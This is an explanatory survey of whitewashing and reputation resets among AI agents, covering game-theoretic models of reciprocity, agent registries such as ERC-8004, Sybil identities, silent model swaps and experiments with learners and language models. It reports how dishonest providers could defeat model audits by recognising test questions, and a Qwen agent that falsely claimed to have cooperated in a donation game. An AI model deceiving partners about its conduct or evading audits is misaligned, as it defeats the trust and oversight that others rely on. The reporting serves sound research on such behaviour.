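# Whitewashing and reputation reset in cooperation among artificial agents

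## Reciprocity, reputation and the ways an artificial agent can shed a record

Whitewashing means dropping a name with a bad record and coming back as an apparent newcomer. It is an old problem in file-sharing networks and online marketplaces. *Peer-to-Peer Multimedia Sharing based on Social Norms* (2011) describes the usual case, in which a member with a low reputation leaves the network and rejoins to get a new identity and a better score. Artificial agents can now do the same. These are programs, mostly built on large language models, that buy services, delegate work and handle money on someone's behalf, sometimes with other programs they have not dealt with before.

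Records matter when strangers deal with each other because they have few other grounds for trust. The risk of losing future partners can keep an agent from cheating, but that risk shrinks if the agent, or whoever controls it, can escape the record. The most obvious way to escape it is to rename the agent, but an owner can also retrain the agent, transfer it to another operator or replace it with a different model. A reputation reset is any event after which a record no longer counts against the party that earned it, whether or not anyone intended that result.

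### Two agents trading work

Suppose a translation agent and a data-cleaning agent agree to do a job for each other, and each must deliver before seeing the other's work. Careful work lowers the payoff of the agent that does it by 1 and raises the recipient's by 2. Junk changes neither payoff. The table gives the outcomes, with the translation agent's payoff first.

| | Data-cleaning agent does careful work | Data-cleaning agent sends junk |
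|---|---|---|
| Translation agent does careful work | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Translation agent sends junk | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

An agent's payoff is 1 higher if it sends junk than if it sends careful work, whatever the other agent does. But if both send junk, each gets 0, when each could have had 1 by sending careful work. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which careful work is cooperation and junk is defection. The four payoffs come from *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001), an economic analysis of online renaming that work on AI-agent markets still builds on.

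Friedman and Resnick acknowledge that some of the interactions they discuss are not pure prisoner's dilemmas, but they use the game because it isolates the temptation to gain at a partner's expense. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli argues that testing current language models on toy games like this one gives poor evidence about real settings, because the games probably appeared in the models' training data and small changes in framing alter the models' behaviour. Her objection applies to experiments that infer an agent's character from its moves, but the payoff table can still be used to show who gains what.

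If the two agents expect to trade again, each can treat the other according to how the other treated it before, which is called direct reciprocity. For example, if the translation agent gets junk on Monday, it sends junk back on Tuesday. This requires a memory of each particular partner, and *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* notes that such memory becomes a problem in large, well-connected populations.

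Now suppose the two agents have never met. The translation agent can still look up how the data-cleaning agent treated, say, a summarising agent, and do careful work only if that earlier job went well. This is indirect reciprocity, which means treating a partner according to how that partner treated others. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes it as drawing on a group's collective memory, whereas direct reciprocity draws on an individual's. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* recounts a very simple model by Nowak and Sigmund, in which everyone has an "image score" that rises by one point after each act of help and falls by one after each refusal, and people help only those whose score is positive.

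In this example, the record is the list of past jobs, and the reputation is what others conclude from it and act on. Two marketplaces that weigh old jobs differently can therefore give the same agent different reputations.

Renaming defeats both kinds of reciprocity. If the data-cleaning agent comes back on Wednesday under a new name, the translation agent still remembers Monday's junk but can't connect it to that name. Anyone who checks the public list has the same problem. In Friedman and Resnick's model, each player learns only the identifier that the other is currently using, so a player can control how far its history spreads by changing its name, which makes it look exactly like a newcomer.

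### What a person keeps together

An artificial agent's name, its history, the system that makes its decisions and the account that gains from them are four separate things. In a person they are tied together. A plumber who botches a job, for example, has a name, a history, a mind that chose to cut corners and a bank account that gained from it, and she cannot easily change one without the others.

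The identifier is the name, account or cryptographic key by which others recognise the agent. The record is the history of conduct attached to that identifier. The decision-making system produces the conduct and includes the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), the prompt that gives the model standing instructions, and the tools it can call. The principal is the person or organisation for whose benefit the agent acts and who can replace it. There is often also a developer, who trains the model, and a deployer, who puts an agent built on it to work, though one company may be both.

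A public registry can collect feedback on an agent without identifying its model or its principal. *ERC-8004* is a standard for registering agents on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a shared ledger that no single company runs. The registry assigns each agent a number, which the owner holds in a wallet, and clients post feedback against that number. The number points to a registration file that lists addresses where others can reach the agent. The owner can edit the file or transfer the number to another wallet. The file has no required field for the model. A developer raised this in the forum thread on *ERC-8004*, observing that agents behave very differently depending on the language model underneath. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) distinguish a protocol identity, which the registry supplies, from an economic identity, and note that nothing in the standard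 ties a registered agent to a verified person or firm.

How easily an agent can escape a record depends on what the record is attached to. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed identifiers for single "instances" of an AI system, an instance being roughly one chat session. They list several levels at which an ID could report past incidents, including the instance, the user, one dated version of a system, and all its versions. Records at the narrower levels are easy to escape. Under their definition, for example, regenerating a response in a chat creates a new instance, so a record kept only for the old instance would not carry over to the new one. A record kept for all versions of a system survives an update, but it also counts earlier versions' incidents against later ones.

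Engineers who build long-running agents draw the boundary of an agent differently. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) defines the lasting agent as its installed identity, its memory, and its code, prompts and tools, and treats the language model as a replaceable part. Zhao and Zhao moved a working agent from Codex to Claude, and it kept its identity, memory, code revision and old task numbers. They do not claim that it behaved the same afterwards. A user who wants unfinished work to continue has good reason to call this one agent, but a trading partner who relied on its record is now dealing with a new decision-maker under the old name.

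### Four routes to a fresh start

A principal who wants to shed a record will compare the gain with the reset cost, which is everything a party loses or pays to start again. Gatta and colleagues stress that this is much more than the price of an account, because the newcomer also has to win back its customers. The ways to shed a record differ in what they change and in how much an outsider can see.

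An agent that takes a new key or account changes only its identifier. It keeps its weights, prompt, tools and principal, and its old record stays attached to the abandoned identifier. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) notes that new identities are essentially free where an identity is a public key. In the draft text of ERC-8004, one form of the registration call takes no information. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration on three blockchains from the standard's launch in January 2026 to 13 May. On Ethereum, 446 batch transactions had created 15,607 agents, nearly half of those registered there, and the largest batch held 182. Most of these agents were probably placeholders with no misconduct to hide, but the figures show how little effort it takes to register a new identity.

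An outsider who looks only at an agent's new record cannot tell that it had an earlier one. The auction site eBay faced this problem early. Members who changed their names kept their feedback, but Friedman and Resnick noted that a member could register again with a new email address and show no trace of the earlier comments. Evidence from outside the record, such as the source of a wallet's first funds, sometimes connects the new identity to the old one.

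Retraining under a new version name changes both the weights and the label. The developer stays the same, the principal usually does too, and some of the old behaviour may survive. Because the label is public, an outsider can see that something has changed but not how much, since a light adjustment and a thorough correction can go out under the same kind of version number. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) offers a statistical check on whether a hosted model is the one advertised, and its trials included models that had received further training. Designers of model fingerprints instead want them to stay stable through further training, so that they reveal where a model came from. A fingerprint could therefore link a renamed version to its ancestor without showing whether the fault that spoiled the ancestor's record is still there.

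When another operator redeploys a system, its weights can stay the same while the account, the deployer and perhaps the principal change. Chan and colleagues describe chains in which one deployer runs a system for a second, who modifies it and serves it to users, but they leave the complications for later work. If clients hold misconduct against the operator, the same system can run elsewhere with a clean record. If they hold it against the system, an operator who wrote a reckless prompt can escape blame. Outsiders see the new operator's name, but they learn that they have dealt with the model before only if the operator discloses it or somebody tests for it.

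The remaining route is for the same principal to replace the model that makes the agent's decisions. If the principal announces the change, it can argue that the bad record describes a system it has scrapped, which may well be true. If it changes the model silently and keeps the old name, the new model inherits a good record it did not earn. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, points out that a caller sees only an agent's advertisement and its responses, so a provider can swap the model without changing the advertisement.

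It is hard to detect from outside when a provider has silently swapped one model for another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists ways a dishonest provider could defeat an audit, such as recognising test questions and treating them specially, or mixing answers from the advertised model with answers from the substitute. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) finds that audits based only on output behaviour or style are of limited use against realistic substitution. It proposes giving a trusted auditor secret verification material, which an ordinary trading partner does not have.

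### Resets that nobody planned

Many breaks in a record come from maintenance. When a provider releases a new version of the model a deployer rents, the agent that earned the earlier record is partly replaced. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for monitoring agents inside institutions, treats this as a blind spot. The institution's ordinary change controls miss the update because the provider made it, so the monitor keeps comparing the agent with a baseline from the old model. The framework proposes requiring the institution to suspend the agent, discard the baseline and readmit the agent only after fresh validation.

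Mittal proposes something similar for open networks, where a change of version would expire the earlier evidence about an agent and force new checks. This would stop a provider from relying on a reputation that its current model has not earned. Mittal's description leaves open the problem that, if unfavourable evidence also expires, a provider could clear a bad record by issuing a new version. How far that would happen depends on how demanding the new checks are. Mittal's paper is a conceptual proposal and reports no trial.

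### One name after another, many at once, or somebody else's

Whitewashing uses identities one after another, as when the data-cleaning agent ruins the reputation of one name, drops it and takes a new one. Sybil identities are several identifiers that one party secretly runs at the same time, usually to fake agreement. For example, the data-cleaning agent's owner might open twenty accounts and have them all praise its work. Both are possible when new names are easy to get, but a measure that prevents one may not prevent the other. The 2011 file-sharing paper gives the example of fixed usernames, which stop a member from renaming but not from registering several times.

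ERC-8004's registry forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can get round the ban by paying for a new wallet. Xiong and colleagues traced reviewers' wallets to the accounts that first funded them and flagged reviewers who shared a source. These made up 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. A shared source of funds is only circumstantial evidence of shared control, so the counts may include some independent reviewers, although the largest groups also reused the same scores and tags across many agents. Sybil identities can also make whitewashing easier. An owner who has kept a spare identity in good standing for a year can abandon a discredited one and use the spare's established reputation, so defences against Sybil identities are relevant to whitewashing too.

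Someone can also buy a good history that another party built, instead of discarding a bad one and starting with none. Economists studied the sale of firms' names well before AI agents existed, and ERC-8004 makes such a sale technically simple because feedback stays with the agent's number when the number gets a new owner. Theft has a similar effect, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that agent IDs could be stolen. Outsiders have more evidence of a transfer than of a switch to a new key, because the blockchain logs every transfer and the registry then clears the agent's payment address. But a transfer is weak evidence that anyone has sold a reputation. Xiong and colleagues found one account, associated with the platform Nookplot, that had received 6,975 agent identities at registration and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses, which looks like a platform giving new identities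 to its users.

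## How a public record sustains cooperation when names cannot change

This section assumes that an agent cannot rename itself, buy another agent's history or run a second account. It keeps one name for as long as it stays, and everything it does goes on that name's record. Even a purely selfish agent may then find it worthwhile to cooperate, depending on how long agents stay, how often they make mistakes and what the record contains.

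### Two agents that keep meeting

Suppose the translation agent and the data-cleaning agent trade every day with the payoffs given earlier. Each gets 1 if both do careful work and 0 if both send junk, and an agent that sends junk in return for careful work gets 2. Suppose also that each agent does careful work until the other sends junk, and sends only junk after that.

The discount factor β is the weight, between 0 and 1, an agent gives to a payoff one day later. It can stand for impatience, the chance that trade will stop, or both. An agent that keeps cooperating gets 1 today, a payoff worth β tomorrow, β² the day after and so on, which adds up to 1/(1−β). An agent that sends junk today gets 2 and then nothing, because its partner never does careful work for it again. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile when 1/(1−β) is at least 2, or equivalently when β is at least 1/2.

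If β is 0.9, for example, cooperation is worth 10 and cheating is worth 2. If β is 0.4, cooperation is worth only about 1.67, so the agent cheats. The threshold rises with the payoff from cheating, so if one act of cheating paid 5, β would have to be at least 0.8.

This argument fails if both agents know when they will stop trading. Neither has a reason to do careful work on the last day, so neither can threaten to withhold it as punishment for cheating the day before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation among language-model agents, avoids this problem by using a weighted coin flip after each round to decide whether there will be another.

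### Strangers without records

In a market with thousands of agents, the translation agent may never meet the data-cleaning agent again, so its own retaliation is a weak threat. In Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), a community can still sustain cooperation even when each agent knows only its own experience. An agent that receives junk punishes by sending junk to everyone it meets, those agents do the same, and cooperation eventually breaks down everywhere. Each agent does careful work to avoid starting a breakdown that would later reach it.

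The threat works only if victims are willing to pass the punishment on. A victim might prefer to ignore the junk, because retaliating against strangers hastens the breakdown. Ellison's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) first solves this with a random signal that everybody sees, which lets all the agents resume cooperating at the same time. Ellison then shows that sufficiently patient agents can sustain cooperation without the signal, and that these "contagious" punishments survive small amounts of noise and remain nearly efficient.

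But the noise has to be small relative to the population. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of sending junk by mistake in any period. There will be about ten mistakes per period, and the chance of a period with none is about 1 in 23,000, so new punishments start in almost every period. Fudenberg and Wolitzky point out in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement* that classic models such as Kandori's leave out noise.

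Friedman and Resnick explain that the result depends on whether the error rate or the population size goes to its limit first. If errors become vanishingly rare before the population grows, contagious punishment keeps the average payoff near 1, the value of full cooperation. If the population grows first and errors become rare only afterward, the best attainable average falls to 0, according to a separate paper by Friedman. Friedman and Resnick consider the second case more realistic for the internet, where they expect at least one error per period. They also worry about malice, and remark of another collective punishment that somebody would probably commit a bad act for fun if that one act could topple a whole social order.

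### Punishing only the offender

A public record lets agents punish a cheater and keep cooperating with everyone else. In Friedman and Resnick's model, a fixed number of agents take part in each period, and at the end of the period newcomers replace a share α of them. The system pairs agents at random and publishes the history of every name. It does not enforce anything, so the agents must do any punishing themselves.

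For the case of fixed names, Friedman and Resnick consider a rule they call the localized punishment strategy. An agent cooperates with newcomers and with any veteran that followed the rule in the previous period, and defects against any veteran that broke it. Defecting against an offender counts as following the rule, so the punisher keeps its good record.

Suppose the data-cleaning agent cheats on Monday and then goes back to following the rule.

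| Day | Partner | Data-cleaning agent sends | Data-cleaning agent receives | Its payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Translation agent | Junk | Careful work | 2 |
| Tuesday | Summarising agent | Careful work | Junk | −1 |
| Wednesday | Any agent in good standing | Careful work | Careful work | 1 |

The agent earns 2 over the three days, instead of the 3 it could earn by doing careful work throughout. Compared with careful work, it gains 1 on Monday and loses 2 on Tuesday. If it also sent junk on Tuesday, it would earn 0 that day instead of −1, but it would break the rule again and face the same punishment on Wednesday.

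The agent suffers the loss only if it is still there on Tuesday, which happens with probability 1−α. Cheating therefore brings a gain of 1 and an expected loss of 2(1−α). The loss is at least as large as the gain when α is at most 1/2. If a tenth of the agents leave each period, the expected loss is 1.8, which is enough to deter cheating, but if 60% leave, it is only 0.8, which is not. Friedman and Resnick do not discount future payoffs, and the chance of staying, 1−α, takes the place of β. It has to be at least 1/2 to deter cheating, the same threshold as for two fixed partners under permanent punishment. The punishment here lasts only one period, but it is harsher because the offender gets −1 instead of 0.

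The agents in this model do not know when they will leave. If the data-cleaning agent knew that Monday was its last day, the threat of punishment on Tuesday would not deter it.

Mistakes do limited damage under this rule. Friedman and Resnick call them trembles and let each agent do the opposite of what it intended with probability ε. By their first proposition, agents still have no reason to cheat deliberately when turnover α is below 30% and ε is below 10%. Errors weaken the threat somewhat, because an offender sometimes gets careful work by accident and a compliant agent sometimes gets junk. The expected loss from cheating becomes 2(1−α)(1−2ε). At the limits of 30% and 10%, this is 2 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 1.12, which is still more than the gain of 1.

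The proposition also guarantees an average payoff of at least 1−2ε. Each delivery of junk raises the sender's payoff by 1 and lowers the recipient's by 2, so it lowers the total by 1. In any period, about a share ε of agents send junk by mistake, and about the same share send it on purpose to punish the previous period's mistakes. The exact average is 1−2ε+2ε². With an error rate of 1%, agents average at least 98% of the payoff from full cooperation. The bound does not depend on the size of the population.

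A public record can sustain cooperation only if everyone sees an accurate history. Friedman and Resnick assume this and leave the reliability of participants' reports for others to study. They mention that eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, urged members to leave negative feedback when a trade deserved it, apparently because members feared getting negative feedback in return.

### How much the record must say

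The summarising agent sent junk on Tuesday because the rule required it. Someone who reads only a list of that agent's actions cannot tell that the junk was a punishment. To judge it fairly, the reader must also know what the data-cleaning agent did on Monday, and may then have to check whether Monday's junk was itself a punishment for something earlier.

Image scoring, the simple model described earlier, leaves these questions out, because a refusal lowers an agent's score whoever the partner is. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, object that this gives an agent no reason to help only partners with good scores. The partner's score doesn't affect the agent's future, so an agent that helps some partners and refuses others must be exactly indifferent between helping and refusing. It would then stop checking scores if looking them up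 took even a little effort.

In standing models, the reason for a refusal affects an agent's standing. An agent improves its standing by helping partners in good standing, but typically not by helping those in bad standing, so it has a definite reason to treat them differently. But, as Clark and colleagues point out, working out one agent's standing takes information about its partners, their partners, and so on without end. In the localized punishment strategy, a platform with access to every trade could work out each agent's standing and publish one flag per agent. Without such a platform, the information may not be available.

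Tewolde and colleagues report no consensus on whether a record needs to include more than a partner's own actions. They cite evidence that rules based only on those actions describe human behaviour better, but they also give an argument for recording more. Some agents cooperate with everybody, including cheats, and leave punishment to others. If a record counts every refusal to cooperate as a fault, these agents look better than the ones that punish.

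Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, work out how much a record has to contain to sustain cooperation. They model a very large population in which agents come and go, records contain errors, and an agent sees only its partner's record. They look for strict equilibria, in which every agent would do worse by changing its strategy. This excludes arrangements that depend on indifference, such as image scoring. They compare records of an agent's own actions with records that also show what each partner did to that agent. They place eBay in the first group and Airbnb in the second, because Airbnb users can look up the feedback that a partner left about others.

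With the payoffs used here, a record of only an agent's own actions is not enough to sustain cooperation. Sending junk damages that record by the same amount whoever receives it, and saves the sender 1 whether the partner does careful work or sends junk. An agent therefore prefers the same action with every partner, whatever the partner's record. A good record brings no better treatment, so the only strict equilibrium is for all agents to send junk.

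Adding the partner's action to the record solves the problem. In one of Clark and colleagues' strategies, agents in good standing do careful work for each other, and any pair that includes an agent in bad standing exchanges junk. An agent keeps its good standing as long as both sides do careful work or both send junk in each of its trades. An agent that sends junk in return for careful work loses its good standing, and regains it after a set number of trades in which both sides send junk. The rule is crude, because an agent that does careful work and receives junk also loses its good standing. But when agents stay a long time and errors are rare, nearly everyone cooperates nearly all the time, and no agent has to trace a chain of earlier partners.

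#### When an agent's own actions are enough

The negative result depends on the payoffs. Let g be the extra gain from cheating a careful partner, and l the loss from doing careful work for a cheat. Both equal 1 in the running example. If l is larger than g, an agent saves more by sending junk to a cheat than it gains by sending junk to a careful partner. The same damage to its record can then deter it from sending junk to careful partners but not to cheats, so agents can treat the two kinds of partner differently.

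The 2019 paper by Clark and colleagues uses a simple rule. Each agent's record is a count of its defections, and two agents cooperate only if both counts are below a threshold. If the threshold is too low, honest agents soon reach it through errors. If it is too high, an agent with a clean record can cheat many times before anyone reacts. The rule can sustain cooperation when g is less than l/(1+l), and with long lifetimes and rare errors the share of cooperators can then reach l/(1+l). With g at 0.5 and l at 2.5, that is about 71%.

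Clark and colleagues (2021) improve on this by splitting time into separate strands. For example, an agent's conduct on a Monday might affect how others treat it only on later Mondays, so an error does not affect the rest of the week. Cooperation can then become almost complete if l > g and either g < 1 or l > g + g². With g at 1, as in the running example, l would have to be more than 2.

Real markets may avoid the difficulty more easily, for example by letting agents decline a trade. In the 2021 model, records of an agent's own actions can then sustain cooperation if refusing to trade gives both sides less than mutual careful work. A refusal hurts the agent that wanted the trade, but nobody is tempted to refuse a reliable partner. Agents can therefore ignore refusals in a record and penalise only junk, without working out whether each refusal was justified.

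The difficulty also disappears when only one side can cheat. For a buyer that wants to deal with careful sellers, a count of each seller's defections is enough, because the buyer has no misconduct of its own to explain. Many trades between AI agents may resemble this more than the translation agent's exchange of work, where both sides can cheat.

### A single mark that one partner sees

Li and Lukyanov (2025), in *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game*, study a record that holds very little information. Each agent trades twice, once when young with an old partner and once when old with a young partner. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets a mark, which only its next partner sees. A known share of agents are honest and cooperate unless the partner has a mark. The rest are strategic and differ in how much they lose if a partner cheats them.

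An old strategic agent always defects because it has no future trades to protect. A young one may cooperate to avoid the mark, because staying unmarked lets it cheat a trusting partner when it is old.

Suppose that 40% of agents are honest, that cheating a cooperator yields 1.5 while mutual cooperation yields 1, and that the losses of strategic agents are spread evenly between 0 and 1. No strategic agent would cooperate without the mark. Li and Lukyanov's formula implies that with the mark, one in six young strategic agents cooperates with an unmarked partner, which raises cooperation among the young from 40% to 50%. The gain is modest, but the record is only one bit and only one other agent sees it.

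When the gain from cheating is large, the model has several equilibria, and a higher share of honest agents can reduce cooperation in some of them. Cheating is worthwhile only against honest partners, so having more of them also makes cheating more tempting.

Li and Lukyanov also find that randomly erasing some marks before the next partner sees them never increases cooperation and may reduce it, because it weakens the penalty for cheating. In the example above, their condition implies that erasing one mark in six would be enough to stop all strategic agents from cooperating.

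This is a strong argument for keeping marks, but it depends on every mark being deserved. If errors also create marks, permanent punishment has a drawback that their model leaves out. In the 2019 model by Clark and colleagues, for instance, almost all agents that stay long enough end up with bad records under any fixed threshold. Friedman and Resnick avoid this by ending the punishment after one period. The offender is still punished before it gets a clean start, whereas random erasure lets some offenders escape punishment entirely.

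### What keeps the punishment on the offender

Contagious punishment works without names, but every result here that relies on a record assumes that a bad record stays with whoever earned it. The models treat the name, the decision-maker and the party that collects the payoff as one player. A player can escape its record only by leaving the market.

Conclusions about records can change completely without this assumption. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) considers records of an agent's own actions when agents can erase entries. If nobody can erase anything, earlier work found that such records sustain cooperation only when being cheated costs more than cheating gains. When agents can erase entries, the comparison suggests the reverse. Cooperation is possible when cheating gains more than being cheated costs, and impossible in the opposite case. (The result concerns equilibria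 that survive small private differences in agents' payoffs.)

Renaming removes an agent's whole record at once, a problem Clark and colleagues leave for future work. In the localized punishment strategy, the data-cleaning agent is punished for Monday's junk only because it has to trade on Tuesday under the same name. If it could return under a new name, the summarising agent, following the rule, would treat it as a newcomer and do careful work for it.

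## How learning agents and language models behave under reputation

In the equilibrium models, players know what a bad record means and expect others to act on it. A trained program may lack both the knowledge and the expectation, so it might settle into defection even though cooperation would earn it a higher payoff, or cooperate out of habit where the theory predicts defection. Researchers have studied this in programs that learn a game from scratch through rewards and in language models that read a description of the game and then choose.

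### Learning what a label means

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, so that actions that bring more reward become more frequent. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021), ten such learners played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with random partners. Cooperating lowered a learner's reward by 1 and raised its partner's by b. Each learner carried a public label of 0 or 1, which its partner saw before acting, and neither label had a built-in meaning. A central judge updated the labels using a fixed norm called stern judging. An agent got a 1 if it cooperated with a partner labelled 1 or defected against a partner labelled 0, and a 0 otherwise.

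Stern judging makes cooperation stable if everyone cooperates only with partners labelled 1. Earlier models, in which agents copy whoever is doing well, predict up to 70 or 75% cooperation among ten agents when b is 5. The learners cooperated far less, even after 10,000 episodes of 200 encounters each. At b = 5, stern judging produced hardly more cooperation than a norm that labelled everyone 0, and even at b = 10, cooperation reached only about 40%.

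Universal defection remains an equilibrium under stern judging. If nobody acts on the labels, a good label brings no benefit, so no learner has a reason to earn one. Each learner also treats the others' current behaviour as permanent. That behaviour is erratic early in training, so defection looks better, and the group settles on it before the labels mean anything.

Anastassacos and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to replace a fifth of the learners with fixed programs that cooperated only with partners labelled 1. This gave the remaining learners a reason to earn that label, and they reliably learned to cooperate. The second was to add to each learner's reward the payoff it would get from playing against itself. This raised cooperation to as much as 75%, but some learners cooperated with partners labelled 1 and others with partners labelled 0. Either convention would work if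 everyone adopted it. When both remedies were used together, cooperation reached at least 90% with fixed programs making up only 5% of the population.

The task became harder when a randomly chosen agent, rather than the central judge, assigned the new labels after each encounter. This agent earned nothing for judging well. The learners now had to agree on how to assign labels as well as how to read them, and they did not cooperate without help. Making half the population fixed programs raised cooperation among the learners to only 30%. Adding the self-play reward raised it to 80%.

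In those more successful runs, the agents usually judged each other only by their latest action, regardless of who the partner had been. Anastassacos and colleagues describe the result as stable. But Clark and colleagues' analysis implies that, with these payoffs, a record of an agent's own actions gives nobody a strict incentive to treat cheats differently from cooperators. The fixed programs, which always treat the two differently, may have kept the result stable.

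### Following an action through other agents' opinions

Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, trace such failures to what they call the influence attribution problem. Suppose the translation agent does careful work for the data-cleaning agent, which immediately lowers the translation agent's own reward. The data-cleaning agent then posts a favourable rating, but the translation agent gets better treatment only after a summarising agent reads that rating some days later. By then, many other encounters have also affected the translation agent's rewards. An ordinary learner sees only its actions and its later rewards, so it needs many samples to work out which action led to which reward.

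The method of Lin and colleagues instead calculates the connection. The learner uses public behaviour to build a private model of how each other agent rates conduct and responds to ratings. It can then use these models to work out how a small change in its own conduct would affect what it receives. Suppose contributing one more unit lowers the learner's payoff by 1 and raises its rating by 0.5. If each point of rating raises the next partner's contribution by 0.8, and each unit received adds 5 to the learner's payoff, the extra unit returns 0.5 × 0.8 × 5 = 2. This exceeds the 1 it gave up, so the learner should contribute more. The reciprocity gradient adds up such effects over all partners and all later encounters. It also includes the effects of the ratings the learner gives, because these change how others behave.

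In the tests, one learner joined a population that followed either stern judging or a related norm. It earned 99% of the payoff from full cooperation, and it did no better with direct access to the other agents' rules. In every setting where the right response depended on the partner, four competing methods learned to give every partner the same response.

This is good evidence that a selfish learner can come to respect a norm without any added reward for good behaviour. But the population already had a working norm, so the learner did not have to help create one, which is what the agents that Anastassacos and colleagues trained in 2021 with Q-learning, a standard method, failed to do together. The same calculation could estimate how much a bad record lowers an agent's payoff, and therefore how much the agent would gain from a fresh one, but the game gives agents no way to obtain one.

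### Gossip among language models

Language models have an advantage over such learners because they have already learned from human text what it means to call somebody a cheat. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models in a donation game. In each round one agent, the donor, could pay 1 to give another agent 5. Nine agents played 36 rounds, no pair met twice, and only the recipient saw what the donor did. In their ALIGN system, the recipient then posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Every message stayed in a log that all agents could read.

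Each agent was instructed to care only about its own long-run payoff, and in the main runs its prompt also included an explanation of how to look for an equilibrium. Agents alternated between giving and receiving. An agent that always donates therefore loses 1 and gains 5 at its next turn, while one that defects may never receive anything again. Donating is worthwhile if 5β is at least 1, so the discount factor β must be at least 0.2. The theory predicts no donations if β is lower, there is no gossip, or the agents know which round is last. The table shows how often agents actually donated.

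| Language model | No gossip, β = 0.99 | Gossip, β = 0.99 | Gossip, β = 0.5 | Gossip, β = 0.1 | Gossip, known last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0% | 100% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 36% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 65% | 52% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking | 0% | 94% | 90% | 27% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
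| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 62% | 50% | 0% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 1% | 24% | 54% |

DeepSeek in thinking mode and o4-mini behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts. GPT-4o mini nearly always donated once there was gossip, even when it had nothing to gain. LLaMA 4 Maverick followed no obvious pattern. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models cooperate when it benefits them and are not inherently selfish. The results for their two strongest reasoners support this well. Kimi K2, which they also class as a reasoning model, fits less well, since it donated about half the time when β was too low for donating to benefit it. Each figure is an average of only five runs, and some runs differed widely. The 60% for Gemini, for example, has a standard error of 22 percentage points.

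Gossip helped less in some other games. When five agents played a simultaneous prisoner's dilemma, Gemini reached only 23% cooperation with gossip and LLaMA 17%. In a game where agents invested in each other, Kimi and Gemini invested nothing even with gossip.

Zhu and colleagues also set up a market with six sellers and six buyers, in which sellers could save money by supplying poor goods. Once buyers could post reviews, sellers running on DeepSeek in thinking mode raised the share of high-quality goods from 11% to 99%. GPT-4o mini sellers raised it only from 0% to 13%, and the agents as a group earned no more than before. For o4-mini, the share was 82% without reviews and 83% with them, although buyers became more willing to pay for the expensive version.

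### How much depends on the prompt

Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a single digit, 0 or 1, and did not tell the agents what it meant. Donations by o4-mini fell from 98% to 20%, and those by Kimi from 73% to 3%. One o4-mini agent reasoned that a signal without an agreed meaning could not enforce anything, so it defected. The Q-learners faced the same coordination problem, but here one added instruction often solved it. When the prompt explained that 1 was positive and 0 negative, donations by o4-mini rose to 99%. Those by Kimi rose to 56%, still below its rate with full messages.

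Other changes had large, hard-to-predict effects. Without the explanation of equilibrium reasoning, LLaMA's donations fell from 94% to 58%, but Gemini's rose from 60% to 91%. When the agents could no longer store their reflections on earlier rounds, Kimi and Qwen stopped donating, while Gemini's donations rose to 98%. DeepSeek in thinking mode stayed at 100% in both cases.

In another variant, donors could post reports of their own actions. Qwen never donated, and its reports were truthful in only 36% of rounds. One Qwen agent reasoned that nobody had a history in the first round, so it could defect and claim to have cooperated.

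For most of these models, a cooperation rate therefore reflects both the model and the particular prompt. The prompt also told the agents to be selfish, rational and far-sighted, and stated the value of β. The experiment thus tests whether a model can work out the value of reputation when the prompt sets out the problem. An ordinary shopping or scheduling agent may never consider the question. Caution is also warranted more generally, because *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) cites a systematic audit in which most reported group effects among language-model agents disappeared or reversed under proper controls.

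### Choosing partners, mediators and contracts

Agents that can choose their partners can punish a cheat by leaving. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) proposed RepuNet in *Beyond the Tragedy of the Commons*. It lets language-model agents form opinions of each other from direct dealings and gossip, and then decide whom to stay connected to. In three scenarios, it prevented cooperation from collapsing. Cooperative agents formed clusters, and exploitative ones ended up isolated. The agents also preferred to share positive gossip, which could give a cheat a better reputation than its conduct deserves.

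Zhu and colleagues object that RepuNet includes altruistic agents from the start and that its tests used only GPT-4o mini. Their own results strengthen the second objection, because of the eight models they tested, GPT-4o mini cooperated most when it had no selfish reason to. A system that works with that model might fail with one that follows its incentives more closely.

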